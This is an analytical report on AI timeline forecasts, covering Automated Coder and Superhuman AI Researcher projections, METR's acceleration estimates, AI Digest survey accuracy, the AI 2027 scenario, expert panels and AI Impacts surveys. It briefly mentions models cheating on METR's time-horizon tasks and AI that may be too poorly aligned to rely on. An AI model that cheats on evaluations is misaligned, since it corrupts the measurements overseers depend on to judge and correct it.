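Kokotajlo drew some confidence from getting nearly the same date all three ways, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head.

The agreement among the three methods does not add much support for their dates, because the same projection of effective compute turns each method's capability level into a date. In the simple uplift calculation, the milestone is about 27 ECI points above the August level. If growth slowed from 15 points a year to 10, the wait would rise from 21 months to 32. The dates based on revenue and time horizons would also move later, so all three original forecasts would be wrong despite agreeing with each other.

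The two kinds of evidence also overlap. The authors used the trend in Anthropic's capability scores to correct the doubling time of uplift, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from the same coding agents that produce the uplift. In addition, a single person chose Kokotajlo's parameters. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift rule before he set his uplift parameters.

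Such overlap can have a large effect. Suppose each of three methods has a standard error of two years. If their errors were independent, averaging the three dates would reduce the standard error to 2/√3, or about 14 months. If the correlation between any two errors were 0.8, averaging would reduce it only to 2 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8)/3), or about 22 months. The 0.8 is hypothetical but seems more realistic than zero.

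The comparison was still worth making, because if revenue had pointed to 2027 and uplift to 2040, Kokotajlo would have known that at least one of his thresholds or growth rates was badly off. Their agreement shows that his guesses are consistent with each other, but not that they are correct. The three authors all used the same model, yet their final medians are more than two years apart, so the results depended more on who chose the inputs than on which kind of evidence was used.

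### What the authors add by judgment

None of the authors adopts the model's output unchanged. Lifland lengthens his forecast to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. An earlier model by the group put a slightly stronger coding milestone in December 2028, while he expected it in 2030, and by August 2026 he thought his later date looked better. He also worries about the model's assumption that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. He gives a 10 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives after October 2070.

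Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 percent chance by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 percent. One of his concerns was that AI might become technically skilled enough to replace programmers but remain too unreliable in its judgment, or too poorly aligned with what people want, for a company to depend on it. These problems already limit uplift, so the trend should partly reflect them. But if they are harder to fix than a lack of technical skill, growth in uplift could slow just as the remaining tasks come to depend on trust.

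All the dates also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with nothing such as government intervention slowing it down. The authors admit that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had been making the assumption while their published material implied otherwise. To forecast when an Automated Coder will actually appear, a reader has to add an estimate of any deliberate delay. This became a practical matter within a month, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

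### The November revision

On November 10, less than three months after the August forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them in response to METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic. It focused on a more demanding milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI that could replace those researchers could presumably replace programmers too. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By November, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

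The authors estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR had attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The total acceleration was 1.9-fold, so AI's share gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. This is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computation, which faster employees do not supply. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4 percent.

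| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
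| Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues list no approach that uses revenue. Extending reported uplift, which is close to the method they had trusted most in August, gives the latest date in the table.

The earliest date comes from running the August model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November. This is a standard way to update a forecast, but it is risky when so few runs qualify. A surprising measurement can mean that progress is following one of the model's fastest paths, or that the model or the measurement is wrong. The authors looked for faults in the model but could not reach firm conclusions. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

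This filtering gives too little weight to the chance that the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, a report would then raise a 4 percent chance that the speed-up was real to only 25 percent. Forecasters with less confidence in the August model could reasonably start much higher than 4 percent. Greenblatt, though, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

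METR's own estimates of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be about 1.24-fold, close to what Greenblatt had expected. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more exceptional. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

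For the Automated Coder, how AI was helping matters just as much. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The speed-up came mainly from people working with AI, so METR's finding does not show how soon a company could do without the people. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 percent.

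## How short-range AI forecasts have turned out

Nobody knows yet whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, but many forecasts for 2025 can now be checked, and some for 2026 nearly can. Most concern benchmark scores or revenue, so they show how well people can predict those quantities, but not whether the quantities are a good guide to capability. Demographers can forecast California's population a year ahead quite accurately, but doing so doesn't help them judge AI capability. Revenue could be hard to predict but still informative once companies report it.

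A forecaster who predicts capability from revenue can make errors both in predicting revenue and in converting it into capability. If revenue errors typically shift the forecast by four ECI points, conversion errors typically shift it by three, and the two are unrelated, the typical total error is √(4² + 3²), or five points. A survey that asks people to forecast revenue measures only the revenue error.

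### Forecasts for 2025

Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey run by the website AI Digest with members of the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, including SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems with checkable answers. Another question was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

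| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |

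The last column is arithmetic on Epoch AI's figures. For revenue, which grows by multiplication, it compares doublings: forecasters expected 1.8 and got 2.7.

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and badly wrong about revenue. The revenue forecast was far off in dollars, with actual revenue almost twice the median forecast. But as a share of the growth that occurred, the error was smaller for revenue than for Cybench and only a little larger than for OSWorld. The difference in accuracy between research and market forecasts is therefore smaller than Epoch AI's conclusion suggests.

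The forecast for FrontierMath was also less impressive than its accuracy suggests. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups happened to give almost exactly the right answer.

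Some of the results are uncertain too. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the beginning and end of the year come from partly different tests. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent. Differences of a few points between forecast and result therefore mean little.

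Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, so the forecasters had a fairly good idea of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58 percent did. But all 111 revenue ranges were for the same question, so one surprising year was enough to make many of them wrong together. This makes the result weaker evidence of overconfidence than if the ranges had been for different questions.

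### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Part of the error came from an outdated starting value. The organisers gave respondents figures that added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion total. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $22 billion, which would have removed roughly 40 percent of the error.

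The rest of the shortfall came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold during 2025, while many respondents who explained their answers expected it to double or triple. They had also read that OpenAI was projecting $11.6 billion in sales for all of 2025. The median forecast of $16 billion for three companies at the end of the year was not much more optimistic than OpenAI's own projection.

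Respondents might have confused annualized revenue with the year's total sales, which would be much lower for a fast-growing company. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualized revenue and only two clearly used the yearly total. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, did misread the question. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she recalls predicting about $17 billion, close to the companies' actual sales for the year. But she got her number by multiplying the starting value, and would have given the same answer if she had read the question correctly.

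The forecast for Cybench, the other large underestimate, also started from an outdated score. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. Forecasters expected a 27-point rise, which would have taken the correct starting score to 72 percent and halved the error. A forecaster can avoid this kind of mistake by spending a little more time checking the latest results.

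Epoch AI suggests two further reasons for the Cybench error. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny.

The revenue error would have caused only a small error in a capability forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, underestimating revenue by a factor of 1.9 means underestimating capability by 15 × log10(1.9), or about four points. At 15 points a year, that is a little over three months of progress. A large error in dollars corresponds to a short delay when revenue is growing several-fold a year.

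### Who took part

The organisers recruited mainly through social media, AI Digest's newsletter and their own networks. According to Epoch AI, nearly three quarters of the respondents reported some professional or academic experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much earlier than the academics in AI Impacts' surveys expected. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

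The benchmark results therefore show only that a self-selected group of people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress could forecast test scores in one year, not that AI experts in general can. Even this group, which expected more from AI than almost anyone else, predicted too little revenue. The group overestimated public concern, predicting that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

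People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but the comparison between the groups is a good reason not to conclude that AI is therefore on track for their median date of 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls that conclusion naive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the survey, and Ege Erdil, who expect human-level AI at very different times partly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. If both forecast benchmarks well, another accurate benchmark forecast won't settle their disagreement.

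The organisers repeated the survey for 2026 and closed entries on January 25. The questions run to the end of 2026, so final scores will come after that.

### AI 2027 against events

A scenario is a stronger commitment than a survey answer because all its predictions have to fit together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what had happened by then.

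| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 80 percent time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times on the graph first published |
| OpenBrain's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising during 2025 | Well behind |
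| Computing power | Rising during 2025 | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The overall estimate was that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, but the figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and their median was 84 percent. Averaging by category was preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

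Revenue was the only measure clearly ahead of the scenario. The summary scores could obscure this because the group averaged revenue with valuation. In an online exchange at Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that an 80 percent score quoted as the revenue result was this average, and that revenue alone was ahead.

The capability measures are harder to interpret. The time horizon forecast has two scores because the group's original graph mistakenly showed faster progress than its model predicted. Actual progress matched the model but fell well short of the graph.

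The forecast for the speed-up of AI research scored badly mainly because the AI Futures Project later revised its estimate of the starting level. The group explained to a reader that it had made the forecast before METR published its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. After reading the results, the group lowered its estimate for early 2025. It still estimated that the speed-up had grown during the year, but only to about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year.

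The SWE-bench score also depends on who does the grading. *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13 points, from 72 to 85 percent. The best score was 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points and only 19 percent of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80 percent for the same model, which would be a gain of 8 points, or 62 percent of the predicted rise, and calls the forecast remarkably close.

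The difference probably comes from whether a model may make several attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues counted only single-attempt scores, because a working engineer doesn't have the hidden tests used to pick the best of five attempts. They also reported that o3's score of 71.7 percent, apparently the source of *AI 2027*'s starting value, was a best-of-five result. Comparing it with a single-attempt score of 74.5 percent makes progress look slower than it was.

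The forecasters used the 65 percent figure to adjust their forecast. If progress continued at that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By August they put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, having dropped some of the older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench. In November they thought AI would probably match the best human researchers during 2027, so the grade for one year was evidently a poor predictor of the next year's pace.

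### The scenario's predictions for 2026

*AI 2027* projected that the leading company would reach annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Its valuation was about $2 trillion when trading opened in November, still below the scenario's figure.

Time horizons show nearly the opposite. According to the AI Futures Project, a central version of its old model predicted an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 120 hours would take a little over five more doublings. If each took four months, the horizon would get there in early 2028, more than a year later than the model predicted.

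A forecaster who tracked the scenario by revenue in October 2026 would therefore have concluded that the world was moving faster than *AI 2027*, while one who used time horizons would have concluded that it was far behind. Both conclusions are uncertain. METR can't measure very long horizons well, and more capable models came out after May. AI's effect on research speed fell between these two results. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in November the group estimated a roughly comparable speed-up of 1.7.

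FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, published its disagreements with the scenario the day it came out. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) saw a plausible but uncertain path for the leading company to reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, the amount needed to pay for the computing in the scenario. They expected superhuman coders to arrive later than in the scenario, because experiments can take weeks or months and companies might prioritize consumer products over automating their own research.

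At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate needed to grow only another 23 percent to reach $100 billion. Even at the slower growth rate of the preceding three months, 2.4-fold a year, it would get there by early February 2027. FutureSearch had expected the leader to be OpenAI, whose reported run rate of about $50 billion would have to double by mid-2027. The revenue that *AI 2027* required therefore looks likely to arrive on time, though perhaps at a different company. This is only weak evidence of when the coders will arrive, because FutureSearch expected them later mainly for reasons related to research and priorities, and a company with high revenue can still have to wait for its experiments.

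### Panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The panel has tended to underestimate AI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although the test's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

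The same thing happened with time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists learned that the longest 80 percent time horizon so far was 1.5 hours, then forecast the longest by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

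Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. Newer data had shown for some time that horizons were doubling faster. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The experts' answers match the old trend, though they may not have calculated them from it. The starting value was also about to go out of date, since Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview when the survey opened.

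The panel's longer forecast looks slow for similar reasons. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. The May measurement was 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, so even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a model would get there in early 2027.

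These errors are hard to reconcile with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents forecast benchmark results fairly well. The panel forecast different tests in different years from the survey, so the comparison is loose. Still, credentials seem to have mattered less than knowing the latest data and being willing to extend a steep trend. This fits the Cybench result, where some respondents who guessed too low had reasoned from the tasks' difficulty.

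### One forecaster's record

Cotra's forecasts are useful because they covered both research and market measures, and she later published how accurate they were. Her 2025 forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. She said this was the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness.

In January 2026 she made new forecasts for the end of the year. The last column below gives the latest relevant figures.

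| Measure | Value when she forecast | Her median | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 167, for GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $131 billion at the end of October, without xAI |
| 50 percent time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | No reliable measurement |

For the ECI, Cotra extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year, and the result was within two points of her forecast with almost four months to go. Her revenue forecast of $110 billion was again too low, though the actual figure is well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. She calls $110 billion a fivefold increase in her post, but it is 3.6 times the starting value. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion, which may well turn out to be closer to the final figure.

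In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written after METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra replaced her time horizon forecast with one of more than 100 hours. She noted that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR's later results can't show which forecast was better, because its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, and both forecasts lie in that range.

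A forecast about a test result may therefore never be settled. Revenue forecasts carry less of this risk because public companies must report their sales, however capable their models become.

Cotra also predicted specific achievements for 2026, five that she thought had an 80 percent chance of happening and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. She judged them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from the AI models Fable, from Anthropic, and Sol, from OpenAI. AI had clearly achieved two of the easier five, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple but playable visual novel. She thought a coherent four-minute film was on track, and was unsure whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party.

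AI had arguably done one of the five harder tasks. Models had settled open mathematical questions important enough for a leading journal, but several people doubted that the models could write the papers. No AI had organised a wedding for a hundred guests, which requires months of sound judgment and dealing with many people.

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look quite accurate. They implied that AI would achieve about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and in August it was on course for roughly that. She acknowledged that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The pattern still fits the results from Andon Labs' businesses, since AI was furthest ahead of her expectations in mathematics and had made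 the least visible progress in organising events.

### Targets that companies set themselves

AI companies also make forecasts about their own research, and sometimes they decide for themselves whether those forecasts came true.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a testable reading of this prediction, in which the systems should be able to do almost all AI research without human help, most other remote scientific work, and the great majority of remote office jobs. He would consider the prediction false if AI is obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027.

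Greenblatt gave it about a 6 percent chance in late 2025. He also compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to work out what progress would be needed along the way. On that timeline, by September 2026 AI would make research engineers about five times as fast and would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months.

The evidence from that autumn conflicts. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, which is ahead of Greenblatt's timeline, but OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on research tasks of two to four hours is very far behind it. The tasks and companies differ, but success on tasks seems to me much better evidence than informal polls. Anthropic's prediction could still come true, though that would take extraordinary progress in a few months.

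Greenblatt's argument relied on a trend that proved too slow. He extrapolated METR's data to a horizon of three hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and Mythos Preview reached it about seven months early. This should make people somewhat less confident in his 6 percent estimate, but it doesn't make Anthropic right, because three hours is still very far from work that takes months.

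Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt judged the 90 percent prediction wrong, although the facts were somewhat complicated. In May 2026, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software. This is much closer to Amodei's prediction, but it came months late and at a company that uses AI more than most.

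Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have been little help in predicting research speed. Greenblatt notes that when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it made them only 20 to 40 percent faster.

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It used the term for a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. On September 6 it announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. A month later, its agents succeeded at 35 percent of research tasks of four to eight hours. The announcement may be true of carefully chosen tasks, but an outside judge who required a higher success rate could easily have decided that OpenAI had missed the target.

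The same difficulty affected the AI Digest survey. Its forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models on hacking, 65 percent on acting independently, and 30 percent on help with biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues had expected the weapons question to have no answer.

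### A small back-test

A back-test applies a forecasting rule to past data and compares the result with what happened. The one below is only arithmetic on published figures. It calculates how much the best ECI score should have risen under two rules. The first adds 15 points for each tenfold increase in revenue, which is the AI Futures Project's rate, and the second adds 15 points every year.

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and then to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in revenue, those increases correspond to gains of 14 and 13 points. The best ECI score rose from about 142 to 154 during 2025, and by another 7 or 8 points by the summer of 2026.

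| Basis | 2025 | Start of 2026 to summer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 14 points | 13 points |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | 10 points | 8 points |
| Steady trend | 15 points | 8 to 9 points |
| Actual rise | 12 points | 7 to 8 points |

In 2025, the forecasts based on Anthropic's revenue and on the trend were both two or three points too high. In 2026, the revenue forecast was off by about five points, compared with about one for the trend forecast. Combining Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's removes the effect of customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, and forecasts based on the combined revenue were about as accurate as the trend forecasts in both periods.

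The result would have been different if the test had ended two months later. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, 13 points above the best score at the end of 2025. The trend implied a gain of 10 points by then, while Anthropic's revenue, which had grown little since July, still implied 13. The revenue match was probably luck, because Anthropic's customers were not paying for a newly released OpenAI model. But the change shows how much the result depends on whether the test ends before or after a major release.

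The choice of company matters as much. OpenAI was the larger company in 2025, and its revenue run rate rose from about $5.5 billion to $20 billion, which implies only 8 points. With two periods and a handful of companies, someone could choose figures that make either anchor look more accurate.

Neither rule was a real forecast, either. The AI Futures Project fitted its revenue rule in August 2026, using data from the periods it is supposed to predict. The trend of 15 points a year also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster at the end of 2024 might have missed that the ECI had begun to rise faster that April and used a rate of about 8 points a year instead.

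The revenue rule also used Anthropic's actual revenue, which a forecaster in January 2025 would have had to guess. With the 3.4-fold growth that the median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected, the rule would have implied a rise of only 8 points. The trend depends only on the date, so it has an advantage for forecasting, even if revenue turns out to be an equally good measure of past progress.

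None of the surveys and gradings described above compares the anchors directly. The AI Digest survey comes close, but its respondents forecast revenue and benchmarks separately and did not have to use one to predict the other. In a direct test, forecasters would use either research data alone or market data alone to predict the same later result, such as the share of a company's coding tasks that AI completes without help. They would have to record their rules in advance and have an outsider judge the result.

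## Expert surveys and the record of forecasting other technologies

AI researchers follow their field more closely than most people do, so their sense of its pace might be a good basis for forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has been asking them since 2016 when AI will reach particular capabilities, and some of their answers can now be compared with events. Forecasters of other technologies have much longer records. They have tested simple rules for predicting costs on dozens of products, including one that predicts technical progress from the number of units produced.

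### When researchers expect machines to do everything

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and each respondent gives three estimates, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averages the curves. The headline date is the year the average reaches 50 percent. AI Impacts separately asks when machines will be able to do every occupation.

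| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put it 122 years away. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, from 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published them in September 2026, but the answers are from a year before coding agents became widely useful. About one in ten invited researchers replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

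The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Researchers may have been responding to the same products as everyone else, in which case their forecasts are not based purely on research. Their expectations for specific abilities changed much less. Of the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

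An older poll makes the trend look less steady. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts polled in 2012 and 2013 gave machines an even chance of reaching high-level intelligence by sometime between 2040 and 2050. The poll's definition was easier to meet, since machines had to handle only most human professions. Still, the 2024 respondents' headline date is about the same as the one a different group of experts gave twelve years earlier.

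### Tasks and occupations

In every survey, the date experts forecast for machines being able to do every job has been decades later than the date for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents give later dates for the automation of all occupations than for all tasks. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also consider several particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before they give a date for all occupations, and thinking about concrete cases may make full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations.

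Other respondents may have answered about adoption, even though they were told in both questions to consider only feasibility. Even Sarma and colleagues, who study these forecasts, describe the occupations date as one that requires economic deployment.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put an even chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a fixed year put it 34 years away. That difference is nearly as large as the 19-year shift in the headline date between 2016 and 2024. AI Impacts averages the two versions because nobody knows which is more accurate.

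Researchers can look impatient or sceptical depending on which date makes the headline. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date, and it combines both sets of answers into one estimate. This prevents selective quotation but doesn't resolve the contradiction between the answers.

Respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most answers, 91. Programming has since become one of the kinds of work where AI agents are most useful. These occupations could still be among the last to be fully automated, but the answers would have been a poor guide to where AI would first take over large amounts of work.

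### Milestones that have come due

The surveys' shorter forecasts are easier to check. Levermore (2023) scored the 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 survey about six and a half years later. He estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. His 90 percent range for the true number was 7 to 15, because some descriptions left room for interpretation and companies might have kept successes private.

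Levermore also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of his post. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

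The score is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster who gave every milestone the same 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. The researchers were good at estimating how many milestones AI would reach, but only slightly better than chance at predicting which. AI had reached four of the eight milestones they had given at least even odds, and six of the other 24. Levermore's method may hide some of their skill, because he rounded probabilities down. If the researchers expected a 10 percent chance after five years and a 50 percent chance after ten, he counted their forecast as 10 percent for the years in between.

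AI learned to write good Python code, transcribe speech as well as people and answer open-ended questions sooner than the researchers expected. They had given each an even chance of arriving within ten years. Folding laundry and beating the best human players at StarCraft took longer than they expected. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than predicted in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. Forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were likewise more accurate when averaged across benchmarks than on individual ones.

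The largest forecasting errors have been in mathematics. In 2016, the researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top journals within 50 years. In 2023, they cut this to 22 years and gave AI an even chance of solving long-unsolved problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI presented a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. If the solution holds up, AI reached the second milestone about 24 years before the even-odds date.

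Levermore warned that accuracy on near-term questions might not carry over to distant ones, and the results in mathematics support him. By the summer of 2026, ten years on, the even-odds dates for 28 of his 32 milestones had arrived. Scoring the list again would test the researchers much better than his early check could.

### Older predictions and moving forecasts

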